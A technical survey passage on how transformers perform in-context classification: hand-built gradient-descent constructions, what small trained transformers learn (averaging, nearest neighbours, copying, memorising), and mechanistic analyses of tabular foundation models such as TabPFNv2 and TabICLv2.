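Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, showed that a transformer can approximate many gradient steps on a broad class of smooth convex losses, including the logistic regression loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes. They replaced the softmax in the attention layers with $\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, divided by the number of tokens.

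Sums of ReLU functions can approximate smooth curves, including the one that turns scores into probabilities. If $s$ is the difference between the logits of two classes, then

$$p \approx \tfrac14\big[\text{ReLU}(s+2) - \text{ReLU}(s-2)\big]$$

is never off by more than 0.12. For the four points it gives 0.65 and 0.575, which is almost exact, because their scores are close to zero. Suppose the query vector of an attention head carries the current classifier's weights and the key vector carries a support example. Their inner product is then $s$, and two heads can supply the two ReLU terms. More heads give a closer fit.

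The network of Bai and colleagues needs $L+1$ layers to approximate $L$ gradient steps. Each step adds a small error, and the total error grows only in proportion to $L$. Early errors don't grow in later steps because a gradient step of moderate size on a smooth convex loss doesn't move two classifiers further apart.

Bai and colleagues regard the ReLU as a technical convenience and point to experiments in which ReLU attention did as well as softmax on many language tasks. They also construct a transformer that first checks the labels, then performs logistic regression if they are classes and linear regression if they are numbers.

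### Exact steps with cross-attention

*On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data* (Wang, Convertino and colleagues, 2025) constructs a network that takes several exact gradient steps and works for any number of classes. Each class has a label vector $u_c$, which the network learns in training and then keeps fixed. For each new task, the network infers a function $F$ that maps inputs into the same space as the label vectors, and the logits are $s_c = u_c^\top F(x)$. If the label vectors are one-hot, $F(x)$ is the list of logits. But the vectors can have far fewer dimensions than there are classes, which matters for a language model with tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

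Let $F(x) = A\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi(x)$ is a list of features and $A$ is a matrix. A gradient step on cross-entropy changes $A$, and multiplying the change by $\varphi(x)$ gives the change in $F$ directly:

$$F_{t+1}(x) = F_t(x) + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u_{y_i} - \bar u_i\big)\,k(x_i, x), \qquad \bar u_i = \sum_c p_{i,c}\,u_c$$

Here $p_{i,c}$ is the probability the current function assigns to class $c$ for support example $i$, so $\bar u_i$ is the expected label vector under these probabilities. The bracket is the residual, and $k$ is the kernel, as in the single-step case. The first step from $F = 0$ is easy because $\bar u_i$ is then the mean of all the label vectors for every example. For later steps, the network needs the value of $F$ at every support example as well as at the query example.

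Wang and colleagues divide each token into four slots:

| Slot | Support example | Query example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $x_i$ | $x$ |
| Label vector | $u_{y_i}$ | 0 |
| Expected label vector | $\bar u_i$ | $\bar u$ |
| Current function value | $F(x_i)$ | $F(x)$ |

The lower two slots are scratch space that the network rewrites at every step. Each step starts with a self-attention layer with two heads. One head updates the function by adding its output to the function slot of every token. Its key and query vectors copy the inputs, and its values are the residuals times $\alpha/n$. Only support examples supply keys and values to this head, since the query example has no label.

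The other head erases the old expected label vector, which the residual connection would otherwise leave in place. The head multiplies the inputs by a large number, so that under a Gaussian kernel each token attends almost entirely to itself, and then subtracts the expected label vector from the slot that holds it. This is exact only in the limit of an infinitely large multiplier, and it assumes that no two inputs coincide. With the duplicate of $(0, 1)$, each copy would attend to both copies, and a Gaussian kernel would subtract the vector twice. Softmax attention avoids this by averaging over the copies.

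A cross-attention layer then fills the empty slot. In cross-attention the keys and values come from outside the sequence, in this case from the table of label vectors. The query vector is the token's current function value, so the attention on class $c$ is

$$\frac{\exp\big(u_c^\top F(x_i)\big)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\big(u_{c'}^\top F(x_i)\big)} = p_{i,c}$$

which is exactly the probability required. The layer returns the label vectors averaged with these weights, which is $\bar u_i$. Here the softmax compares classes, not examples.

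With one-hot label vectors and a step size of 1, the function slot of the point $(1, 0)$ contains $(0.3, -0.3)$ after the first step. Cross-attention turns these values into the probabilities $(0.65, 0.35)$. The next self-attention layer subtracts the probabilities from the label $(1, 0)$ to get the residual $(0.35, -0.35)$, as in the table of four points.

The network's output layer performs the same calculation for the query example when it turns $F(x)$ into class probabilities. The construction therefore repeats, inside the network and for every support example, a calculation that ordinary classifiers do once at the end. Because the output layer does this calculation after the last step, $L$ steps need $L$ self-attention layers but only $L-1$ cross-attention layers between them.

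### A stationary point of the training loss

Wang and colleagues prove that weights which carry out gradient descent are a stationary point of the training loss, a point where the gradient is zero. The theorem covers several layers and both kernel and softmax attention, and it concerns the average loss over all possible tasks, not over a finite training set. Its assumptions include the following:

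- Rotating all the inputs of a task together does not change how likely those inputs are.
- The same rotation does not change the probabilities of the labels.
- The attention weights depend on the inputs only through the products $x_i^\top B x_j$, where the matrix $B$ combines the key and query matrices.
- The cross-attention layers already compute the expected label vectors exactly.

The proof relies on symmetry. If every $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, as in the construction, no direction is special, so the gradient with respect to $B$ is also a multiple of the identity. Gradient descent from this starting point therefore only rescales the similarities. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the gradient must become arbitrarily small during descent.

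A stationary point need not be a minimum. For example, gradient descent on the loss $a^2 + (b^2 - 1)^2$ ends at $a = b = 0$ if $b$ starts at exactly zero. The gradient vanishes there, but the loss is 1. If $b$ starts even slightly away from zero, it moves to 1 or −1 and the loss falls to 0. Training normally starts from random matrices, which are not multiples of the identity, so it could leave the symmetric path in the same way. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a network of $L$ layers will carry out $L$ gradient steps once training has converged, as Wang and colleagues take it to suggest. The two-layer regression network of von Oswald and colleagues, for example, learned GD++ instead of two plain gradient steps. The theorem also assumes the cross-attention layers, so it gives no reason to expect training to produce them.

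### Constrained and free networks on artificial tasks

The experiments compare two networks. The constrained network has attention matrices in the form the construction requires and learns little beyond the label vectors, the step size and the kernel width. Its results show how well gradient descent works. The free network learns its attention matrices, so only its results can show whether training finds gradient descent.

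The main artificial task has 25 classes, five of which are likely in any one context. Each of the five has a random centre in ten dimensions and is most probable near it. The network receives ten labelled examples, about two per likely class. With one layer, the free network nearly matched the constrained one in accuracy and loss, given enough training contexts. With two steps, it nearly matched it again, but needed more than 25,000 training contexts, while the constrained network needed fewer than 5,000.

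Wang and colleagues also trained constrained networks with one to six steps on 2,048 contexts. One step gave good accuracy, a second improved it noticeably, and further steps improved the loss more than the accuracy. The four-point example shows how this can happen, since its second step makes every prediction more confident without changing any predicted label.

A smaller task made the weights easier to examine. The inputs are points in a square divided into four quadrants, each assigned one of 20 classes. The labels are so noisy that even predictions based on the true probabilities would be right less than 60% of the time. With one layer and 100 examples per context, the free and constrained networks had similar accuracy for Gaussian, Laplacian, exponential and softmax attention. They also had similar accuracy for linear attention, but it was much lower, as one would expect when the classes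 meet at corners.

The trained matrices of a softmax layer had the predicted form. The key and query matrices used only the inputs, their product was close to a multiple of the identity, and the value matrix carried only the label information. This is strong evidence that the layer performs a single gradient step. The evidence for two steps is weaker because it consists of agreement in average accuracy and loss, which a network that corrected its errors in some other way could also produce.

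### Images

To test on photographs, Wang and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 900 for training and 100 for testing. Each task has five classes with ten labelled images each. The inputs are 512-dimensional features from VGG, an older image network. The label vectors have four dimensions, which is enough to place five classes at equal distances from one another.

The baseline for the constrained network was linear probing, which trains a new linear classifier on the support set of each test task, here for 500 passes over the data. With one gradient step, the attention network had slightly lower accuracy and a higher loss than linear probing. With two or three steps, it matched linear probing almost exactly. The second step therefore gave a small improvement, and the third added almost nothing.

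The network learned its step size, kernel and label vectors from thousands of similar tasks, while linear probing started from scratch on each task. This may explain how two or three steps could match hundreds. VGG networks also normally train on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the features probably already separated the 100 test classes, leaving little for the gradient steps to correct.

### Children's stories

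The last experiment turns next-word prediction into a classification task with 50,257 classes, one per token. Wang and colleagues trained a constrained network and an ordinary transformer on two collections of simple children's stories. Both models had one layer, eight attention heads and 512-dimensional token vectors. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded each model's endings to 200 unfinished stories, giving marks out of ten for grammar, consistency, plot and creativity.

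Both models' endings scored well below the true ones. About half of each model's endings were poor, often because the text became repetitive. The transformer scored somewhat higher than the constrained network, and adding an MLP after the constrained network's attention layer nearly closed this gap.

The constrained network has about 8,000 weights in its attention layer, and the transformer has six million. Their total sizes are proportionally much closer, because each network also learns a vector for every token, which adds nearly 26 million weights.

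The experiment also provides little evidence about learning from labelled examples. In the constrained network, positions in the text serve as the inputs, and the tokens at those positions serve as the labels. Attention depends only on position, so the network gives the tenth token the same weight whatever the word is. It cannot find an earlier, similar phrase and copy what followed, as a few-shot rule would. It has only one layer and so takes only one gradient step, which means its success is no evidence for repeated steps or for the cross-attention they require.

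### MLP layers instead of cross-attention

Language models after GPT-3 generally have no cross-attention layers, but they have an MLP after every attention layer. *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (Fan, Rosu and colleagues, 2025) uses the MLP to approximate the expected label vector, with its weights trained jointly with the rest of the network.

This can work because $\bar u_i$ depends only on $F(x_i)$, which the token already contains, and on the label vectors, which are the same in every task. For two classes, the ReLU formula given earlier is an MLP with two hidden units. The MLP can subtract the old expected label vector while adding the new one, so the erasing head is not needed. But the label vectors must then be part of the MLP's trained weights, and the approximation may be poor for scores outside the training range.

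Fan and colleagues' experiments do little to test repeated gradient steps. Their network first computes new features from all the labelled and unlabelled examples in the context, then classifies with a gradient step. They use a single step unless they note otherwise, and for that step the expected label vector is the known starting mean. On points from the surface of a cylinder, the network reached about 90% accuracy with a quarter of the 100 points labelled, roughly five to seven points above the best alternative. The new features, rather than repeated steps, account for that gain.

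A 2026 proof about logistic regression in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* also divides the computation between attention and an MLP. Attention sums over the examples, and the MLP approximates part of the update. *On the Role of MLP Layers in Transformer ICL with Categorical Outcomes* (Banerjee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies what MLP layers contribute.

### How far a standard transformer is from these designs

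| Source of the class probabilities | Layers for $L$ steps | Match with gradient descent | Main difference from a standard transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several ReLU attention heads | $L+1$ | approximate | ReLU instead of softmax |
| Cross-attention to the label vectors | $L$ self-attention, $L-1$ cross-attention | exact, if the erasing head is sharp enough | a table of classes that every cross-attention layer can read |
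| MLP | $L$ attention, $L-1$ MLPs between them | approximate | scratch space in each token for the function and the expected label |

All three designs have modest depth, and the MLP version has the same order of layers as a standard transformer. Ordinary self-attention could also replace cross-attention if the sequence contained one extra token per class, like the placeholders of the HyperTransformer, because it could read the label vectors from those tokens. All three designs assume that each example is already paired with its label, and they omit layer normalisation between the steps.

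The mask in many language models is a more serious difference. The query example comes last, so it can still attend to the whole support set, which is enough for one step. A second step needs the updated classifier's prediction at every support example, and that prediction depends on the later examples too. If the four points appear in the order listed above, a masked layer lets $(1, 0)$ attend only to itself. Its probability after one step is then 56% instead of 65%, so its residual in the next step is too large. If we simply added a mask to the exact construction, each support example's classifier would be fitted only to that example and the ones before it, and the layers would no longer take gradient steps on the loss of the whole support set. Bai and colleagues do note that many of their results can be extended to masked transformers.

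## What small transformers learn when trained on classification tasks

Apart from the single-step rules, most of the designs so far exist only as hand-chosen weights. To see which rule a transformer learns, researchers have trained small ones on large numbers of short classification tasks. The outcomes include class averaging, nearest neighbours, copying and memorising. The outcome depends on the training data and on how much of the rule the researchers fixed in advance.

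### Class averages and a learned matrix

Two sets of proofs from 2024 concern a linear attention layer trained on classes that form Gaussian clusters. For two classes with labels +1 and −1, the layer gives the query example $x$ the score

$$s = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} W x$$

and the sign of the score decides the class. The matrix $W$ combines the key and query matrices, and it is the only part that training changes. With equal class sizes, the bracket is half the difference between the two prototypes. The layer therefore uses class averages whatever $W$ is, and training only settles how it compares them with the query.

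*On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) assumes that all classes in all tasks share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, that the classes are equally common, and that their means have equal length once $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales the space. Under these assumptions, the best possible classifier multiplies the difference between the true class means by $\Sigma^{-1}x$. The layer matches it if $W = 2\Sigma^{-1}$ and the support set is very large. Shen and colleagues prove that gradient descent on cross-entropy, averaged over unlimited tasks, converges to a matrix close to $2\Sigma^{-1}$. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of the training support sets. They prove a similar result for any number of classes.

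The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to noisy directions. Suppose the class means differ by 2 along one axis and by 1 along another, and the variances are 4 and 1. The plain inner-product rule gives the first axis twice the weight of the second, while the learned rule gives them weights of 0.5 and 1. This method is linear discriminant analysis, which normally estimates the covariance from the labelled examples, but the trained layer has stored it in $W$. In experiments with three classes, this gave the layer a clear advantage over ordinary discriminant analysis when examples were few, and the advantage faded as the support set grew.

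As in regression, the stored matrix makes the layer less accurate when the covariance changes. The layer also errs when one class is more common than the other, because it has no term for class frequency. Suppose two classes on a line have means 1 and −1 and variance 1, and 80% of examples belong to the positive class. A query at −0.3 then has a 69% probability of being positive, but the layer puts it at 35%. Shen and colleagues found that three-layer transformers with softmax attention tolerated changes in covariance and in the lengths of the means better than the single linear layer did.

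Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, study how many training tasks the layer needs. In each task, the two class centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, at equal distances along a random line. Gradient descent on a finite set of tasks drives $W$ towards the direction of the smallest matrix that classifies every training query correctly with a margin of at least 1. For $d$-dimensional inputs with unit noise, the proof requires training centres much further than $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin. Under this condition, one labelled example per training task is enough, and about $\sqrt{d}$ tasks can suffice if the test tasks are easy. With more training tasks and enough support examples, the layer still works when the test classes lie much closer together and when some labels are wrong, although its training data contained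 no wrong labels.

In high dimensions, the trained layer can repeat the wrong labels in its support set and still classify new examples almost as well as possible. For example, suppose the dimension $d$ is 10,000, each class centre lies 30 from the origin, $W$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and one of the ten support examples is mislabelled. If the query is the mislabelled example, its inner product with itself adds about 10,900 in favour of the wrong label. The other nine examples contribute about 900 each against it, or 8,100 in total, so the layer returns the wrong label. For a new query, the nine correctly labelled examples contribute about 8,100 to the right class and the mislabelled one subtracts about 900, so the layer classifies it correctly.

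A network that returns the label it has just received for an example may therefore be averaging, not copying.

### Nearest neighbours and thresholds

Softmax attention can become sharp, which lets it implement other rules, such as nearest neighbour. In the nearest-neighbour theorem of Li and colleagues, the labels are random and the training target is the label of the nearest example. Their proof tracks two numbers during training. One sets how sharply attention falls off with distance, and the other sets how strongly the layer ignores the query's own token, which has no label. Both grow without limit, and the second stays larger than the first.

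After training, the layer still acts as a nearest-neighbour classifier on points drawn from a different distribution on the sphere, as long as the nearest example is clearly closer than any example with a different label. The proof assumes specially chosen starting weights, but training from random weights also worked in experiments with 16 to 64 examples in 8 or 16 dimensions.

Random labels make class averages useless, and the training target is defined by the nearest-neighbour rule. The theorem therefore proves that training can find this rule when no other rule fits, but not what training finds with ordinary classes. For the closely related $K$-nearest-neighbour rule, *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* proves that no finite weights let one layer solve every problem in a single pass if the margins can be small. Softmax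 weights change smoothly with distance, whereas the rule gives equal votes to the $K$ nearest examples and none to the rest.

Some classes have a sharp edge, and then the examples next to the edge matter most. Le, Lok and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, study the simplest such case. A decision stump is a classifier with one test on one feature. Here each example is a number $x_i$ between 0 and 1, with label $y_i = 1$ if it lies at or below a hidden threshold and 0 otherwise. A softmax head estimates the threshold as a weighted average of the examples:

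$$\hat\tau = \frac{\sum_i x_i \exp(a\,y_i + b\,x_i)}{\sum_i \exp(a\,y_i + b\,x_i)}$$

The parameter $a$ raises the attention scores of positive examples, and $b$ raises those of large ones. A negative example near 1 scores about $b$, while a positive one near the threshold $\tau$ scores about $a + b\tau$. The positive one scores higher only if $a/b$ exceeds $1-\tau$. When this holds and both parameters are large, nearly all the attention goes to the largest positive example, which lies just below the threshold.

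Le and colleagues prove that gradient descent first brings $a/b$ to about the level that the smallest training threshold requires. It then sharpens the attention more and more slowly, with $b$ growing as the fourth root of training time. With $m$ training tasks of $n$ examples each, the error on a new task with $N$ examples is at most on the order of $1/\min(m,n) + 1/N$, up to logarithmic factors. In experiments with $N = 4{,}096$, raising both $m$ and $n$ from 64 to 512 reduced the 95th-percentile error at the hardest thresholds from 0.160 to 0.027.

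A prototype rule, which averages the examples in each class, would do badly here. With a threshold of 0.7 and evenly spread examples, the class averages are 0.35 and 0.85. The rule puts the boundary halfway between them, at 0.6, and misclassifies every query between 0.6 and 0.7 however many examples it has. A nearest-neighbour rule puts the boundary halfway between the largest positive and the smallest negative example. Away from the ends of the training range, this midpoint is the best possible estimate of the threshold, and its average error is half that of using the largest positive example as the estimate. Le and colleagues point out that two heads attending in opposite directions could compute the midpoint, but they don't prove that training finds this arrangement.

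The training target is the true threshold, which ordinary classification tasks don't provide. The proof also assumes error-free labels, a known feature and direction, and attention that starts out fairly sharp.

### Copying with two layers

In all these theorems, each token already combines an example with its label. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) gives items and labels separate tokens. Each sequence alternates eight items with their labels and ends with a target item whose label the network must predict. Each item is a noisy copy of its class's 63-dimensional vector. A typical run has 512 or 1,024 classes, which share 32 labels, and each class keeps its label throughout training. The network has two masked attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP that turns their output into a label.

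After training on suitable data, the network's attention has the form of an induction head, the match-and-copy mechanism that other researchers had already found in language models. It works in four steps:

1. In the first layer, each label attends to the token just before it, which is its item.
2. The layer writes the item's content into a separate part of the label's token.
3. In the second layer, the target attends to the label whose stored item matches it.
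4. The layer copies that label to the target's position, where the MLP reads it.

The first layer thus builds the paired tokens that the earlier constructions require as input, and the second takes a sharply weighted vote. On Reddy's data, copying would return the same labels as the classical nearest-neighbour and prototype rules, because the items of a class are nearly identical and random vectors in 63 dimensions are nearly orthogonal.

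Accuracy rises slowly at first, because the network learns to choose at random among the labels present in the sequence. When the sequence contains eight of the 32 labels, this raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. The network then suddenly starts attending to preceding tokens and to the correct label, and accuracy jumps to nearly 100%.

Reddy explains the jump with a small model in which the two layers depend on each other. Let $a$ now be the strength of the first layer's attention to the preceding token, and $b$ the strength of the second layer's matching. With $n$ pairs in the sequence, the attention on the correct label is roughly

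$$\frac{e^{u}}{e^{u} + 2n}, \qquad u = b\,\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + n}$$

With $n = 8$ and both strengths, $a$ and $b$, at zero, the correct label gets 6% of the attention. Raising only $a$ to 5 leaves it at 6%, raising only $b$ to 5 brings it to 10%, and raising both to 5 brings it to 88%. Each layer does little until the other works, so the loss hardly changes for a long time and then drops steeply. The process also depends on the MLP, which has to be able to read the copied label.

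The slow phase helps because guessing randomly among the labels in a sequence trains the MLP to read them. When Reddy used only eight labels and put all of them in every sequence, this guessing no longer raised accuracy. Only two of six runs learned to copy, and the other four ended with a worse solution. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024) holds parts of a network's activity fixed during training and reaches a similar explanation, identifying three subcircuits whose interaction produces the jump.

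Networks take longer to learn harder recall tasks. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measures how long a network takes to learn to recall which token followed another earlier in the sequence. The time grows as a power of the number of token pairs (exponent 2.25) and of the vocabulary size (exponent 0.79). Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes training almost five times as long.

### Reading the context or storing the labels

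Because Reddy's classes keep the same labels, the network could also ignore the examples and memorise the label for each class. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues studied which of these a transformer learns to do. They trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of Omniglot characters and labels, and varied how often each class appeared and which classes appeared together. According to Reddy, three features of the data mattered, all typical of language: many classes, "burstiness" (a class that appears in a sequence tends to appear there several times), and a few common classes alongside many rare ones.

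Reddy's two-layer network reproduced these effects, and his simplified task makes it easier to see why they arise.

- More classes, or more variation within each class, make memorising slower, so copying develops first.
- More examples of the target's class in each sequence make copying easier to learn.
- If some training sequences contain no example of the target's class, copying fails on them, and the network ends up memorising.
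- If the frequency of a class is inversely proportional to its rank, the network memorises the common classes and copies the labels of rare ones.

Reddy's explanation is that whichever mechanism lowers the loss first removes most of the pressure to learn the other. A network can also learn both when solving the task requires both. Adding some sequences made entirely of new classes, which only copying can solve, was enough to produce this result.

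Copying lasted in Reddy's runs, as the winner of such a race should. It did not last in a network that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They used rotations and reflections to expand Omniglot to almost 13,000 classes and trained on 12,800 of them, each with its own fixed label. Each training sequence held two images with their labels and a query image from one of the two classes. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs.

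Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in some test sequences, so that a network that copied from the sequence would give the swapped label and one that relied on memory would give the label from training. Early in training, the network copied. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it showed both abilities but relied increasingly on memory, and eventually it stopped copying.

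The final strategy relied on both memorised labels and the context. The network did barely better than chance when the correct label was missing from the sequence, but its accuracy reached 98.7% when the correct label was present, even next to the wrong image. It had learned which label each character should have, but used this only to choose between the labels in the sequence. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

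Singh and colleagues used causal interventions to locate the change in the first layer. Earlier versions of the network, including those that copied, behaved almost as before when given the finished network's second layer. When they froze the first layer during training, the strategy stopped changing. The attention patterns suggest how the first layer causes the change. While the network copies, first-layer heads attend to the preceding token, so a label's token carries information about its image. Later they attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer then turns each label into a typical embedding of its class, which the second layer matches with the query. That would be a prototype rule with the prototypes stored in the weights, but they could not verify it directly.

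Because the two strategies share a second layer, they help each other as well as compete, hence "coopetition" in the title. When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, the network learned much more slowly than on the original data. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on the original data. But a network that had fully learned to use stored labels never began to copy when they switched it to data that allowed both strategies.

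Copying fades in this setting because the query and the matching image are different drawings of the same character. To copy, the model has to match two variable drawings, whereas to use memory it only has to match one drawing with a fixed label. When Singh and colleagues made the two images identical, this disadvantage disappeared and copying lasted to the end of training. The same change preserved copying in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs for as long as they trained it.

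### Number of classes and length of training

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the shift between strategies with a single formula. In its classification task, all the training sequences come from a fixed collection of items, each with one of two labels. Each sequence contains noisy copies of some of these items with their labels, and the query is a noisy copy of one of them. The paper compares the transformer with an ideal memorising predictor, which assumes that every item comes from the fixed collection, and an ideal generalising predictor, which assumes that items can be new.

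With few items the transformer's outputs matched the memorising predictor, and with many the generalising one. For intermediate numbers they matched the generalising predictor first and the memorising predictor after longer training. After $T$ training steps, the formula for the log odds in favour of memorising is

$$g\,T^{1-r}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data, and $\Delta C$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the simpler, generalising predictor prevails. Later the difference in loss outweighs it. The constants $g$ and $r$, and one more that sets the strength of the penalty, are the only quantities that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to the transformer's outputs. Across many variants of the classification task, the formula's predictions agreed with the transformer's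 92% of the time on average.

The switch comes when the two terms are equal, at

$$T^* = \Big(\frac{\Delta C}{g\,\Delta L}\Big)^{1/(1-r)}$$

More items make memorising more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, so they delay the switch. If $r$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio in the bracket would make the delay four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed that the delay grows faster than the number of tasks, though their experiment involved estimating the contents of urns, not classification. They also found that wider MLPs led to more memorising.

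The formula describes which predictor the network's outputs resemble. It does not describe the circuit that produces those outputs or how long that circuit takes to form. It also does not explain why Singh and colleagues' network learned to copy more slowly when copying was the only option. A preference for simple solutions would not predict this slowdown, but the fact that both strategies share a second layer does.

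### Which data favour which rule

| Rule | Training data that favour it | What the researchers fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Class averaging | compact clusters with a shared covariance | the averaging, through the form of the linear layer |
| Nearest neighbour | labels that change over short distances | the rule, through the training target |
| Copying from context | many classes, with the query's class always among the examples | that a matching example is available |
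| Memorising | few classes with fixed labels, or long training on varied examples | that labels stay the same across sequences |

These experiments best test whether a network uses context or memory, because the same network could do either. They give much less evidence about which in-context rule a network tends to learn. A linear layer can only average, and tasks like Reddy's cannot distinguish averaging from nearest neighbours. The softmax layers of Dragutinović and colleagues were less restricted, and in low dimensions they learned to take a vote among a few neighbours, but they received each example already joined to its label. Nobody has yet compared the rules directly by giving a network like Reddy's several scattered examples of each class and checking whether its second layer selects one of them or averages them all.

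## Tabular models: a weighted vote in one, class prototypes in another

Tabular foundation models are pretrained transformers that people use on real data, unlike the small transformers of the last section, which were each used in a single experiment. The model receives a table with some labeled rows, for example patients with known diagnoses, and predicts the labels of the other rows by in-context learning, in one forward pass. It learns to do this from large numbers of synthetic tables. Each new table has its own columns and classes, so the model can't rely on labels stored in its weights and has to learn the classes from the labeled support rows.

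Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, asked which simple rule reproduces the predictions of the tabular models TabPFNv2, Mitra and TabICLv2. They used 49 classification datasets with two to ten classes and gave the models 80% of the rows as the support set, roughly 120 to 1,600 examples, which is far more than in the few-shot image tasks. The average accuracies are almost equal, at 85.4% for TabPFNv2, 86.0% for Mitra and 86.4% for TabICLv2. Biloš and colleagues conclude that TabPFNv2 and Mitra behave like an attention-weighted vote and TabICLv2 like the prototype rule. The models do differ, but the evidence for these particular rules is weaker than this summary suggests.

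### From table to tokens

TabPFNv2 has 12 layers and about 7 million weights, and represents a table cell by cell, with neighbouring columns grouped in pairs. Each layer runs attention across the rows within a column and across the columns within a row. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026), the labels form an extra column in which each query row has a dummy value, and the model's prediction comes from that cell after the last layer. Attention across columns can therefore gather a row's features into its label cell, and attention across rows can then compare the query's label cell with those of the support rows.

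Mitra, with 76 million weights, also attends in both directions and keeps a separate label slot in each row. Unlike TabPFNv2, it encodes all columns the same way, so reordering them doesn't change its predictions.

TabICLv2 first compresses each row into a single vector. It then adds each support row's label to its vector and runs a 12-layer transformer over the rows. The transformer's input is close to the paired input that the constructions in earlier sections assume. The 12-layer transformer has 26 million of the model's 28 million weights.

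### Criteria for a match

Biloš and colleagues call a rule a "faithful surrogate" for a model if it meets four conditions:

- Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
- Its labels agree with the model's at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8, a measure that discounts agreement by chance.
- It still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the parts the rule names.

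The fourth condition is the most demanding. For a vote in one layer, it would require flattening the attention in all the other layers and checking that the vote still predicts the output. But for TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues list evidence under this condition from flattening the attention in the voting layer instead. That can show that the model needs this attention, but not that the vote is enough to produce the answer.

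They also state that the rules describe input-output behaviour, not internal computation. The interventions are therefore the main evidence on whether a model relies on its rule.

### A late vote in TabPFNv2 and Mitra

In TabPFNv2, the candidate rule uses the attention that the query row pays to the support rows in layer 9, counting from 0. It adds up this attention class by class and averages over the layer's six heads:

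$$\hat p_c = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h=1}^{6}\;\sum_{i\in S_c} a_i^{(h)}$$

This formula requires no fitting. Layer 9 has the sharpest attention across rows on all 49 datasets, which makes it a narrow kernel in the terms used for softmax attention. Its average entropy is that of attention split evenly among about six rows, compared with about 23 rows in layer 0.

The probabilities from TabPFNv2's vote have an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's, and the vote's accuracy is 80.4%, against 85.4% for the model. This 5-point gap exceeds the 3-point limit, although the vote meets the criteria on 40 of the 49 datasets individually. Mitra's vote, also read from layer 9, has the same correlation and a gap of 4.5 points. Biloš and colleagues say that this gap keeps Mitra's vote from fully qualifying, but TabPFNv2's larger gap should count against its vote too. In a later version of Mitra with the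 same architecture but different training data, the best vote comes from layer 12, so the architecture alone doesn't determine where the vote happens.

The match gets worse as the number of classes grows. For TabPFNv2, the average correlation falls from 0.93 with two classes to 0.88 with three to eight and 0.80 with ten. Biloš and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatch to the MLPs in layers 9 to 11. Weighting all heads equally may also contribute. On some two-class datasets, a single head's vote has a clearly negative correlation with the model's prediction, so that head attends mostly to rows of the class the model does not predict. Later weights could reverse the sign, as in the inverted averaging suggested for the HyperTransformer, but an equal average counts such a head as a vote for the wrong class.

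The main causal test replaces the layer-9 weights with equal weights for all support rows. On ten datasets, this cut accuracy from 87% to 49%. This is roughly what the vote rule predicts, because with equal weights each class receives its share of the support set and the largest class always wins. Always guessing the largest class gives about 50% accuracy on the full benchmark. But other kinds of damage had similar effects. For example, disabling the MLP in any single layer reduced accuracy to about 42%, so Biloš and colleagues call the layer-9 attention necessary but not sufficient.

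TabPFNv2's vote also relies on a similarity that its earlier layers have largely constructed, rather than on the distance between raw inputs. Distances between the rows' representations in layer 8 explain about 48% of the variance in the layer-9 attention, while distances between the raw inputs explain only 22%.

### Class clusters in TabICLv2

For TabICLv2, the candidate is the prototype rule, applied to the rows' final representations. It has 85.4% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the model, and predicts the same label as the model on 92% of query rows.

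Other simple rules do just as well on these representations. The five nearest neighbours reach 85.6% and agree with the model slightly more often, on 94% of rows. A new linear classifier reaches 85.9%. When each class forms a compact cluster, all of these rules give nearly the same labels, as they did in Reddy's copying task. Biloš and colleagues prefer prototypes because they need no fitted parameters and reveal the geometry, which is a reasonable basis for choosing how to describe the representations. But the results show only that the final representations form class clusters, not that the model's own output layers, which are an MLP, compare a query with class averages.

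Neither rule reproduces its model's confidence. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is about 0.04 for both models, but 0.20 for the vote on TabPFNv2 and 0.46 for prototypes on TabICLv2. For prototypes this may be a minor problem, because Biloš and colleagues turn raw distances into probabilities without fitting a scale. Fitting a single scale factor would change the confidence without changing any predicted label.

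No simple rule fits TabICLv2 on regression. The model explains about 80% of the variance in the labels across ten datasets. Predicting from the five nearest neighbours in its final representation explains 58%, and a linear readout does worse than always predicting the mean. The regression version of TabPFNv2 also uses the weighted vote, but with much softer attention. Flattening the attention in layer 9 lowers that model's explained variance only from 79% to 59%.

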